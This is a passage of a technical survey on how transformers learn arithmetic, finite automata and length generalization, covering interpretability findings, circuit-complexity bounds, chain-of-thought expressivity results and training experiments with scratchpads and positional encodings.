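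*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) reports a large effect from an even smaller change, putting a space between digits. The researchers trained a six-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on a million 4×4 problems chosen to include many carries. With spaces, three runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%. Without them, a single run reached 1%. The likely reason is that the network predicts each digit from the position just before it. If that position holds another digit, the network has to use it both to represent that digit and to work out the next, while a space leaves the position free for the carry. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation against others, such as the extra computation that additional positions allow.

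They did find the carry, or something very close to it, at those spaces. The activations form a ring, with position on the ring corresponding to the size of the carry. To check whether the network uses it, they used activation patching, replacing the activations at one space with those from another problem that had a different carry but nearly always the same column sum. When they did this for column 3 after the fifth of the six layers, the digit changed to the one implied by the other carry in 84% of cases. Because the column sums match, the swap can't show whether the activations represent the carry or the running total, but both are intermediate values of the algorithm. The remaining errors were mostly in the middle digits and almost always off by one. Estimating the carry slightly wrong would explain such errors, whereas a network that recalled fragments of old answers would have no particular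 reason to make them.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the dependence on distant digits comes from the one-pass set-up rather than from multiplication itself. If the products of all pairs of binary digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, long multiplication needs only a local rule, applied repeatedly. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits and then made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. This is compatible with the findings of Bai and colleagues, whose networks had to answer in one pass. The grid also does part of the multiplication in advance by supplying every digit product. Transformers trained on the same grid predicted a single step with 100% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to zero when the software applied that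 step repeatedly to numbers larger than those in training, so learning a step perfectly at training size may not be enough to compose it.

### Shortcuts through step-by-step processes

Multiplication is difficult in two ways: the model must find the right digits and carry a result forward. Finite automata isolate the difficulty of carrying a result forward. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t), which gives the new state from the old state and the current input. For example, a light switch has the states on and off, and the input at each step is either "flip" or "leave alone".

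A transformer with a few layers cannot go through 100 flips one at a time, but it can count all the flips so far in one parallel operation and check whether the count is odd. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls correct solutions of this kind shortcuts and proves that they exist for every finite automaton. For automata in general, the pairwise method that makes the list problem shallow also works, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

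They then trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. Memorization cannot explain this, since training included at most a million sequences, and even an automaton with only two possible input symbols allows 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of that length.

Accuracy fell when the proportion of flips changed, even when the sequence length stayed the same. A sequence of 100 random inputs almost always contains between 30 and 70 flips, so the network can learn which of those counts are odd but gets little or no practice with a count of 90. Its errors did depend on the number of flips in this way, although Liu and colleagues did not trace the counting inside the network. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. A transformer that wrote down each state and had a built-in preference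 for recent tokens kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

This may also explain why Dziri and colleagues found near-perfect accuracy in-distribution and collapse outside it. Instead of recalling pieces of computation, a network could combine its inputs by a sound method but depend on a part, such as the odd-or-even check, that it learned only for familiar values.

A transformer can solve hard problems of a familiar kind and still fail on an easy but unfamiliar one. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small transformer on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. It solved 99.9% of 3,000 random boards but failed on a board one move from the solution, because random boards are almost never that close to solved.

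Later work on permutations, where each step reorders a set of objects, suggests that trained networks do not all learn the same method. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that some language models showed signs of combining steps hierarchically, while others also used whether the overall permutation was even or odd. A model using either algorithm would show the matching signs, but the signs alone do not prove that it uses that algorithm.

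A transformer's design affects which solution it learns. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) compared BERT, a transformer whose layers each have their own weights, with ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. Each problem was a chain of statements in shuffled order, such as "b is a flipped", and the network had to find the value of every variable. After training on chains of four, both networks solved chains of that length. ALBERT also did well on the fifth and sixth variables of longer chains, while BERT scored at chance (50%).

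In a smaller ALBERT, each statement drew mostly on the statement before it in the chain, as it would if the model ran a loop. In the matching BERT, the later layers attended largely to a single token in the first statement. Redman and colleagues note that they have not shown by intervention that ALBERT runs a loop.

The study mainly concerned continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. The researchers trained the networks on three sets of chains in turn, each with its own flipping operation. ALBERT learned the later sets faster than the first, but both networks forgot the earlier sets almost completely unless about 1% of the old problems stayed in the training data. Keeping the old problems did not teach either network to combine the separately learned operations, even though ALBERT's solution looked more general. On chains that mixed the operations, the small ALBERT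 got the fifth variable right about 35% of the time without old examples and nearly 60% with them, compared with 85% after training on mixed chains from the start. Adding mixed chains gradually closed this gap for ALBERT but not for BERT, whose early shortcut seems to have persisted.

### Arithmetic in large language models

Unlike the networks above, which learned a single task from scratch, general language models learn arithmetic as one skill among many, and the best-known account of how they do it describes a less orderly process. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied four open models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on problems such as 226 − 68. In the 8-billion model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the answer. Most responded to simple patterns. One neuron was active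 in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of certain answers, and 158 ends up with the highest total. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern. Switching off all the neurons of one type cut accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy fell more on problems that fit the pattern than on others. These causal tests show that the heuristics contribute to the answers. But people chose the categories, and a neuron qualified if its strongest inputs overlapped with a category by 60%. The models also read each number up to 1,000 as a single token, and the researchers point out that a model that reads separate digits might work differently.

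Later studies suggest that heuristics and digit-by-digit computation can coexist. In a small exploratory analysis, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that many neurons of this kind in Llama 3 8B belong to separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identified neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for the units digit and the tens digit of a sum, matching features previously reported by other researchers in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neurons that each appear to follow a separate heuristic may therefore carry out a digit-by-digit procedure together.

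The same neurons are also used across different question formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved an addition or subtraction in one format but not another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures. These neurons are in the later layers, where the successful run already contains the answer, so the copying may have just transferred a finished result. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about where the failed calculation went wrong.

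In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the columns that produce it. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. Together they are worth 1.51 hundreds, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The model's activations varied smoothly with the value before rounding down, and errors clustered where that value was close to a whole number. At 0.98, for example, a small disturbance turns a carry of 0 into 1.

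In these models, a single step looks like an estimate that is usually good enough. Nikankin and colleagues found that models activated at least as many heuristics on problems they got wrong as on problems they got right, but the heuristics supported the correct number slightly less. This is more consistent with a per-step accuracy slightly below 100% than with recall of stored computations. However, the evidence comes from a few models and short calculations, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

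None of these studies shows how a large reasoning model multiplies. Such a model can write out its working, so each pass may need to compute only 7×8 + 4 rather than the whole of column 3. When Satariyan and colleagues let their small network write its steps, it reached 100% within 13,000 training steps, but they excluded that version from their analysis because the computation was then in the text. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) examined small transformers that wrote down each state of an automaton, and attributes their success to their ability to retrieve the previous state from the text. For a reasoning model, an attention tree that gathers ten digit pairs at once may matter less than reliably finding the right number among thousands of tokens of its own working.

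## Proofs about what a transformer can compute with and without written steps

Bai and colleagues' two-layer network multiplies four-digit numbers in one pass. For several kinds of task, theorists have answered, without training a network, whether any setting of the weights lets one pass solve the task at every input length n. Most of their negative answers depend on unproved assumptions. Their positive answers show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

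### Why one pass is shallow

The proofs treat a transformer as a circuit, which is a computation graph whose values are single bits and whose nodes, called gates, each apply a simple operation to their inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this work. The central class of problems is TC0, which contains everything that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a depth that stays the same for every input length n. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Gates may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow as a power of n.

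The hardest operation in a transformer layer is taking weighted averages over all positions. Fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can average n numbers if each has about log n bits, roughly enough to write down a position in the text. Each layer is therefore a fixed-depth circuit, and since the number of layers doesn't change with n, so is the whole transformer, which places it in TC0. Li, Liu and colleagues prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that if the precision is a constant number of bits, a transformer can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class without majority gates.

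Multi-digit addition and multiplication can both be done at fixed depth. For addition, a circuit can work out all the carries at once, instead of one column at a time as in the school method. Column k produces a carry exactly when there is a column j, either k itself or one to its right, whose digits add up to at least 10, and the digits in each column after j, up to and including k, add up to at least 9. A circuit can check all these conditions in parallel, which puts addition in AC0. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore incorrectly lists multi-digit addition among the things a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute. Multiplication amounts to adding many shifted numbers, which majority gates can also do at fixed depth, so it is in TC0.

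The list problem is in TC0 too, at least with numbers between −5 and 5. Let D_i = dp_i − dp_(i+1), the amount by which the best sum improves when position i becomes available. The recurrence then becomes

D_i = max(0, a_i − D_(i+1)),

starting from 0 beyond the end of the list. D_i is always a whole number from 0 to 5, so this is a finite automaton with six states that reads the list from right to left. On [3, 2, 1, 5, 2] it passes through 2, 3, 0, 2 and 1, which add up to the best sum, 8. A zero or negative number resets the state to 0. A positive number reverses the order of the states and may merge some of them. Apart from resets and mergers, the automaton only has to know whether the number of reversals is odd or even, and classical results on automata place machines of this kind in TC0. Marking the chosen numbers takes a second automaton, with the states "free" and "blocked", which is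 equally easy.

Fixed-depth circuits can therefore solve two of the three tasks in *Faith and Fate* at every input length. The third task, logic puzzles, can be much harder in general, but there are only finitely many puzzles with a handful of houses, so a large enough network could store the answers. Dziri and colleagues noted that transformers can express all three tasks. A limit on expressivity cannot by itself explain the failures they found, although a particular model may have too few layers or too little width for a particular problem size.

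### Tasks believed to lie outside TC0

A fixed-depth circuit can track where each cup in a row ends up after n swaps of two cups if there are four cups or fewer, but nobody knows of one that can do it for five. The five-cup task is complete for a class called NC1, so if TC0 contained it, TC0 would contain everything in NC1. Other tasks are complete for larger classes.

| Class | What it allows | A complete task |
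|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Two-input gates, with depth growing as log n | Tracking five cups, or evaluating a nested formula of ANDs and ORs |
| NL | Memory of about log n bits, with lucky guesses allowed | Deciding whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another |
| P | Any time that is a power of n | Evaluating a circuit that is given as part of the input |

Each class contains the ones above it, and NC1 contains TC0. L lies between NC1 and NL, and allows the same small memory as NL but no guesses.

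These limits describe what happens as n grows, and they may matter only for very long inputs. The pairwise method that Liu and colleagues used for automata would combine a million cup swaps in about 20 rounds, and large models have dozens of layers. A proof that tracking five cups is outside TC0 would mean that every fixed transformer fails on long enough sequences, but not that any existing model must fail at 100 swaps.

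Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has proved that TC0 differs from P. If the two are equal, fixed-depth circuits could do everything in the table. The lower bounds proved so far are very weak. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, states that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute whether a string of length n has an odd number of ones, where c is about 2.41. At depth 5 the exponent is about 1.012, while TC0 permits any fixed exponent. Proving a bound of this form for an NC1-complete task, and for every c above 1, would separate TC0 from NC1.

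That entry still recorded the question as open on 10 August 2026. AI systems have since settled so many old problems that the assumption needs checking again:

- In early October, OpenAI released 372 results. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, singles out proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of L = BPL, and notes that P ≠ NP was missing. L = BPL means that random choices add nothing to computations with very little memory, which leaves open whether L equals NL or P.
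- Later that month, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, reported. That hypothesis concerned the running time of algorithms for a logic problem called 3-SAT, and the theorems about transformers discussed here don't use it.
- A Claude model proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The proof concerns circuits that add and multiply.
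- Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a new lower bound for general Boolean circuits, on the task of finding duplicates in a list. It is only slightly above n, far too low to separate these classes.

None of this decides whether TC0 equals NC1, and no one had announced an answer by early December 2026. Most complexity theorists expect the two to differ, but this is only a belief, and many of them also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

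### Looking up one fact after another

Some limits can be proved without relying on unproved assumptions, by counting the information that can move through a layer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, which means looking up one fact and using it to look up another. For example, a text might give the mother of each of n people and then the employer of each mother, followed by the question of who employs Anna's mother.

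In a single attention layer, the position that holds the question attends to both tables at once. The layer has not yet identified Anna's mother, so the information it collects from the employer table has to work for any mother. Each of the H heads returns a weighted sum made up of d numbers, plus a total weight, all at p bits each, so the layer collects H(d + 1)p bits. The employer table holds about n·log₂n bits for n people. If that is more than the layer collects, the layer must get some questions wrong. With 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16-bit precision, the layer collects 12,480 bits, so errors become unavoidable at about 1,220 people.

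A second layer removes this obstacle, since the first can fetch the mother and the second her employer. Writing down the mother's name also removes it. Yuan and colleagues describe layers as rounds of communication and width as the bandwidth of each round. Chen, Peng and Wu extended the argument to deeper networks in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024). For any fixed number of layers, they construct a chain of lookups that a text-generating transformer can follow only if its width grows as a power of n. With one more layer, an exponentially narrower network is enough. They also prove, again without assumptions, that a chain of thought can make a task exponentially easier.

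These results come closer than the TC0 bound does to the common idea that each layer allows one more dependent step. But they apply to tables too large for the network to summarise, and a five-house puzzle or a four-digit product contains far less information than such a table.

### What each written step adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, treat the number of written tokens as a resource, like time or memory. If a transformer may write t(n) tokens before answering, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

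- it can solve every problem that a Turing machine, the standard model of a step-by-step computer, solves in t(n) steps;
- it can solve only problems that a Turing machine solves in t(n)² + n² steps;
- it can solve only problems that a Turing machine solves with t(n) + log n cells of memory.

| Tokens written | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
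| About n | Every finite automaton, including the five cups |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal gave L as the limit for about log n tokens, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report the tighter limit shown in the table. The tighter limit follows from counting the possible chains of thought. Ten binary symbols can form only 1,024 texts, and in general the number of possible texts of length log n grows as a power of n. A circuit can therefore check every possible chain in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the transformer would have written, and read the answer from the one chain that passes. A very short chain of thought adds nothing that a larger fixed-depth circuit could not do, although it may help a particular model of limited size.

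The proof for linear chains is constructive. For the six-state automaton in the list problem, the transformer receives the list in reverse order and writes one state per token: 2, 3, 0, 2, 1. To write the third state, it needs the previous state, 3, which is the last token written, and the third number in the reversed list, which is 1. A small feed-forward network then looks up max(0, 1 − 3) = 0 in a table of all possible cases. Every pass does the same small computation, so the depth of the whole chain no longer matters.

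Finding the third number is the difficult part, because attention computes averages. A count of 3 appears as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/7 at position 7, so the two don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call a layer-norm hash. The network forms the vector (q/i, 1/i, −q/i, −1/i), where q is the count and i the position, and rescales it to length one, which cancels out the position. A count of 3 always gives (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20, and two such vectors have a dot product of 1 only if their counts are equal. An attention head can therefore attend directly to the matching item.

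A Turing machine can also overwrite its tape, but the transformer cannot erase what it has written. Each token therefore records a change: the new state, the symbol written and the direction the machine moved. To read the symbol at the machine's current location, the network adds up the past moves to get that location, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. This takes one token per machine step, plus the tokens for the answer.

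The construction assumes a modified form of normalization and slightly unusual attention, which can select one position exactly or average evenly over several. Numerical precision also has to grow with the logarithm of the total length. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought is unlimited, so that broader result does not need the unusual attention.

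One of Merrill and Sabharwal's negative results depends on a different assumption, that parsing cannot be done in roughly n² time. If that is true, about n tokens are not enough to recognise every context-free language (the kind of nested structure found in programming languages). The best known parsing method is as fast as matrix multiplication, for which Fakti.bg reports a new exponent of 2.25. That is closer to 2 than the earlier record, but it does not disprove the assumption.

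### Arithmetic, dynamic programming and circuits

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of analysis to nested arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, with all numbers taken modulo a prime. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed-depth transformer whose size grows at most polynomially with input length can solve these problems at every length without written steps. A transformer of constant size can solve both by writing out the usual derivation, simplifying one part of an expression at a time or eliminating one variable at a time.

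Feng and colleagues' theorem on dynamic programming covers problems where the number of stored values grows at most polynomially with n, and each value depends on a bounded number of inputs and earlier values through a function that a small network can compute. The recurrence for the list problem fits this description, so for any maximum list length, there are weights that would let a transformer correctly write the kind of scratchpad Dziri and colleagues used. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, transformers failed to predict answers directly but learned to produce correct step-by-step solutions when trained on enough of them.

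Li and colleagues proved a more general result. With T written steps, a fixed-depth transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, even at constant precision, if its embedding size (the length of the vector that represents each token) grows with log n. In the proof, each written token holds the value of one gate, which later passes can look up. In experiments on cup-swapping tasks, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation, written steps greatly raised accuracy, especially for transformers with few layers.

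T is the number of nodes in the computation graph, not its depth. A wide, shallow computation takes a parallel circuit little time, but this construction writes a token for every node. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers has n² digit products, so doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the number of tokens, and each token is another chance for a mistake.

### How many steps a task needs

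A transformer need not write every node, because each pass can do some work in parallel. The theorems above limit how many tokens this can save. Since log n tokens add nothing to TC0, any task outside TC0 needs a chain that grows faster than log n. And because t tokens can replace at most about t² + n² machine steps, a problem that takes time n⁴ needs at least about n² tokens. Such problems exist by the time hierarchy theorem, so this second bound doesn't depend on whether TC0 equals NC1.

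For everyday algorithms these bounds are loose. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves tighter ones for a range of algorithmic problems, matching the best constructions up to logarithmic factors. For example, to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a hard-attention transformer must write a number of tokens proportional to the string's length.

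Their networks use hard attention, where each head reads a single position. This makes counting much harder than with softmax attention, which can average over the whole text and can in principle determine whether a count is odd or even in one pass. The bound may therefore understate what real models could do. It may still describe what they learn to do, since transformers often need written steps for tasks in TC0.

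### Subtasks that make learning possible

The odd-or-even task also shows how a network can express a solution that it cannot learn. Suppose the input has 40 bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in an unknown set of 20 are ones. There are about 138 billion such sets. A simple circuit can compute the answer for any one of them, and solving a system of equations would identify the right set from a modest number of examples.

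Gradient descent instead changes the weights according to how well the network's outputs correlate with the correct answers. Any two of these sets give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs, so a set that is wrong by only one bit matches the correct answers no more often than random guessing. Whatever the network currently computes, its squared correlations with all 138 billion candidates add up to at most 1, so its correlation with a typical target is too small to give gradient descent much guidance.

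Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that intermediate results can remove this obstacle. If the training text includes the running answer after each relevant bit, the first label is a copy of one input bit, and each later label combines the previous label with one more bit. The task becomes 20 small searches among at most 40 candidates each. The network can identify the right candidate because it always matches the label, while a wrong one matches half the time.

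Their theorem applies to any task that splits into simple subtasks, each depending on a bounded number of earlier results, if the number of subtasks grows at most polynomially with n. It covers a simple recurrent network trained by gradient descent, so it does not directly apply to transformers. Still, the multiplication experiments fit it well, because the running total that enabled Bai and colleagues' network to succeed is an intermediate result of this kind.

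The condition that somebody supplies the correct subtask results is demanding, because a person who can label the running answers in the 40-bit task already knows which 20 bits matter. Reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers does not supply these results. The original difficulty would remain in this task, because a chain of thought that includes one wrong bit still ends in the right answer half the time.

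### From existence to reliable execution

Three claims about a transformer are easy to confuse: weights exist that solve a task, training finds them, and the trained model then carries out the solution without mistakes. If no weights solve a task at every length, training cannot produce them, so a proof against the first claim also rules out the other two. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their positive theorems establish only the first claim, and that transformers may not learn to use intermediate steps effectively even when suitable weights exist.

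Training can fail to find a solution that exists, as with the hidden set of bits. It can also find weights that solve every training problem but fail on longer ones, because short examples rarely determine which of many rules the network learns. A model that has learned the right rule may still execute it unreliably. In the proofs, attention picks out exactly the right token and the lookup table is always correct. A real model's attention also puts some weight on thousands of other tokens, and each step has a small chance of error, so errors can accumulate.

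These proofs considerably narrow the possible explanations for the 2023 failures. GPT-3 could not multiply larger numbers without written steps, but a fixed-depth circuit can, so the proofs give no reason to blame the task's reasoning depth. They give even less reason when the model uses a scratchpad, because a constant-size transformer could write correct steps for the list problem at any chosen length. The remaining explanations are that training did not teach the model a rule that works beyond the lengths it saw, or that the model made errors in applying the rule it had.

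## Training experiments on problems longer than those seen in training

The proofs leave open whether training on short problems can produce a rule that also works on long ones. Since 2021, researchers have tested this by training transformers on problems up to a certain length and giving them longer ones. Most use addition, copying or parity (deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones), because one rule solves each task at every length and a program can generate unlimited examples.

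### Scratchpads in training and in the prompt

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, introduced scratchpads, in which a transformer writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They finetuned language models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. For 29 + 57, the model learned to write that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 plus the carry gives 8, and finally 86. On sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while accuracy with a scratchpad rose with model size. The benefit seems to depend on writing the steps at test time. When Nye and colleagues trained models with scratchpads and then retrained them to answer directly, the scratchpad training made no significant difference.

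Scratchpads did not make the models reliable even on problems of the size seen in training. On small polynomials, a finetuned model with 8 billion parameters answered 31.8% correctly without a scratchpad and 50.7% with one.

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues finetuned Google's LaMDA models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on parity problems of 10 to 21 bits and on small programs that set variables to true or false in 3 to 8 steps. The models were nearly perfect at those lengths, but accuracy fell quickly on longer problems, which went up to 40 bits and 19 steps. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

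In one version of the experiment, every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones varied. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones got 100% of those right and did no better than chance outside that range. The counting shortcut Liu and colleagues described would produce this pattern.

Finetuning on scratchpads also failed. On strings longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they got right on shorter strings. An accumulation of small errors would not make those early steps less accurate, so the models had apparently not learned to find the right bit in a longer input. Anil and colleagues added padding to keep the distance between each bit and its scratchpad entry the same, which helped but did not solve the problem.

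Scratchpads in the prompt worked much better. Anil and colleagues rephrased parity as a series of coin flips and showed a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters a few short worked examples with numbered steps. Without any finetuning, the model could write correct scratchpads for up to 20 flips. When they also finetuned the model with such examples in the prompt, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the scratchpad, whereas models finetuned without examples in the prompt made far more errors per step at unfamiliar lengths. Combining finetuning with prompt examples helped little on the variable programs, which the original model handled poorly. Anil and colleagues suggest that the prompt extends a skill the model already has, while a skill learned through finetuning remains tied to the training lengths.

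### One sum in two formats

The failed scratchpads, including those that Dziri and colleagues later used with GPT-3, spelled out the right steps but did not make it equally easy to find the inputs at every length. Addition shows how much this matters. In the usual format, a training example looks like this:

457+268=725

The model has to write the 7 first. The hundreds digits add up to only 6, so it must already have accounted for the carry from the ones to the tens and from the tens to the hundreds. It also has to match each digit of the second number with the corresponding digit of the first, and the distance between them changes with the length of the numbers.

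The alternative format gives the answer in reverse and puts a letter before each digit to mark its column:

a4b5c7+a2b6c8>c5b2a7

Now the model starts with the ones, adds 7 and 8, and writes 5. For the tens, it finds the two digits marked b and adds 5, 6 and the carry, which it can work out from the ones column. However long the numbers are, each step uses only two neighbouring columns, and the letters show where they are. Researchers call these letters index hints.

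Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained small transformers from scratch on both kinds of format. Without hints, the models did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training. With hints, they could add longer random numbers, whether they wrote the answer in the usual order or in reverse. But random numbers rarely produce long chains of carries, so Zhou and colleagues also tested 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain (a three-digit example is 381 + 619 = 1000). Models that wrote the answer in the usual order could not extrapolate to these sums at all. Most models that wrote it in reverse were perfect once the training sums went beyond 40 digits.

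Models that wrote the answer in the usual order also learned to extrapolate to the hard sums when the training set contained carry chains of every length in equal proportion. A model tested on random numbers can therefore appear to have learned to carry when it has only learned to handle short chains.

Index hints double the length of the answer, and their results vary from one training run to the next. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites a later experiment in which models that differed only in their random seeds ranged from nearly perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums to 0% on 90-digit ones.

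### Short programs that a transformer can run

Zhou and colleagues proposed a general account of which tasks transformers can learn on short problems and still solve on longer ones. It uses RASP, a programming language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. A RASP program can apply a function to every token, or compare all pairs of tokens and average the selected ones, but it cannot loop. Their restricted version, RASP-L, also forbids arithmetic on positions, except for checking which of two comes first or moving to the next one. A program cannot calculate the middle of the text, for example.

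According to their conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalize to longer problems if three conditions hold. One transformer must be able to produce the correct next token at every length, a short RASP-L program must describe how, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits it. Their results agree with this:

| Task | Short program known | Trained up to | Tested at | Result |
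|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | 60 | 150 | Nearly perfect |
| Copying, all symbols different | Yes | 40 | 50 | Perfect |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | 60 | Median accuracy 50% |
| Copying, only two symbols | No | Various | 50 | Fails |
| Parity, answer only | No | Various | 5 or more beyond training | Chance |
| Parity, scratchpad with index hints | Yes | Over 35 | 50 | Most runs perfect |

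In the copying task where every symbol is different, the model can search the input for the symbol it has just written and copy the one after it. In the task that uses only a's and b's, that symbol appears many times, so the model has to keep track of its exact position in the input.

The conjecture also explains why scratchpads sometimes help. Parity needs a loop, which RASP-L lacks, but a scratchpad turns each iteration into a separate prediction. For the bits 00110, the model reads a0b0c1d1e0, starts from "even", and writes "odd" after c and "even" after d. A badly chosen scratchpad can lower accuracy. Zhou and colleagues wrote a natural-looking one for finding the most frequent symbol, and it did so because producing its steps was harder for a transformer than the original task.

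The conjecture summarises experimental results, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that trained networks contain these programs. People search for the programs by hand, so failing to find a short one is weaker evidence than a proof that none exists. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) are sceptical of the conjecture because they expect a large transformer with random initial weights to mix many computations together. A short program could therefore exist without being easy to learn.

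Abbe and colleagues proposed the inductive scratchpad, in which the model computes each new state from only the question and the previous state. This is meant to give the model the same kind of input at the hundredth step as at the third. With an ordinary scratchpad, the text the model has to search grows with every step.

### Telling the model where each token is

Attention by itself does not account for word order, so most transformers add information about position. The simplest method, absolute encoding, learns a separate vector for each position. Other methods, such as the rotary encoding used in many current models, represent the distance between two tokens.

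*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared five types of transformer on reasoning and mathematical tasks, four with some form of position encoding and one with none. On problems longer than those in training, the transformer without position encoding did best. It can still recover some information about order because each token attends only to earlier ones. At position t, for example, the network can compute 1/t. Scratchpads did not always help, and the results depended heavily on the scratchpad's format.

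Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, found that absolute encodings did better than none, the opposite of what Kazemnejad and colleagues found. They attribute the difference to the training set-up. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained only on the first part of the range of positions, so the vectors for later positions were never trained, whereas Huang and colleagues trained the vectors for every position. The poor result for absolute encodings in the earlier study is therefore weak evidence about whether the model had learned the rule.

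Removing position encodings has not solved the problem for general language models either. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Its performance still degraded on longer texts, though less than that of a comparable model with rotary encoding.

McLeish and colleagues designed an encoding specifically for arithmetic, called Abacus embeddings, which restarts the position count at each number. With the digits reversed, every ones digit gets index 1 and every tens digit gets index 2, so the indices show which digits share a column without extra letters to mark them. During training, the count starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so even short sums train the vectors for high indices. Models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy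 on 100-digit sums, where an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

The models could also add 120-digit numbers, six times the training length, whereas the previous record was two and a half times the training length. The random starting index explains why the limit is around 120 digits. A 20-digit number that starts at index 100, the highest starting value, ends at index 119, so higher indices never appear in training. A wider range of starting values would raise the limit but would require more training.

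Parity shows the same dependence. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes models trained on parity scratchpads for strings of 10 to 40 bits and tested on strings of up to 200. They extrapolated much worse when the researchers replaced an encoding that links related positions. In both cases, someone who knew the algorithm had specified which tokens belong together. This is easy for columns of digits, but a logic puzzle or a legal argument has no obvious numbering.

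### Models that train on their own answers

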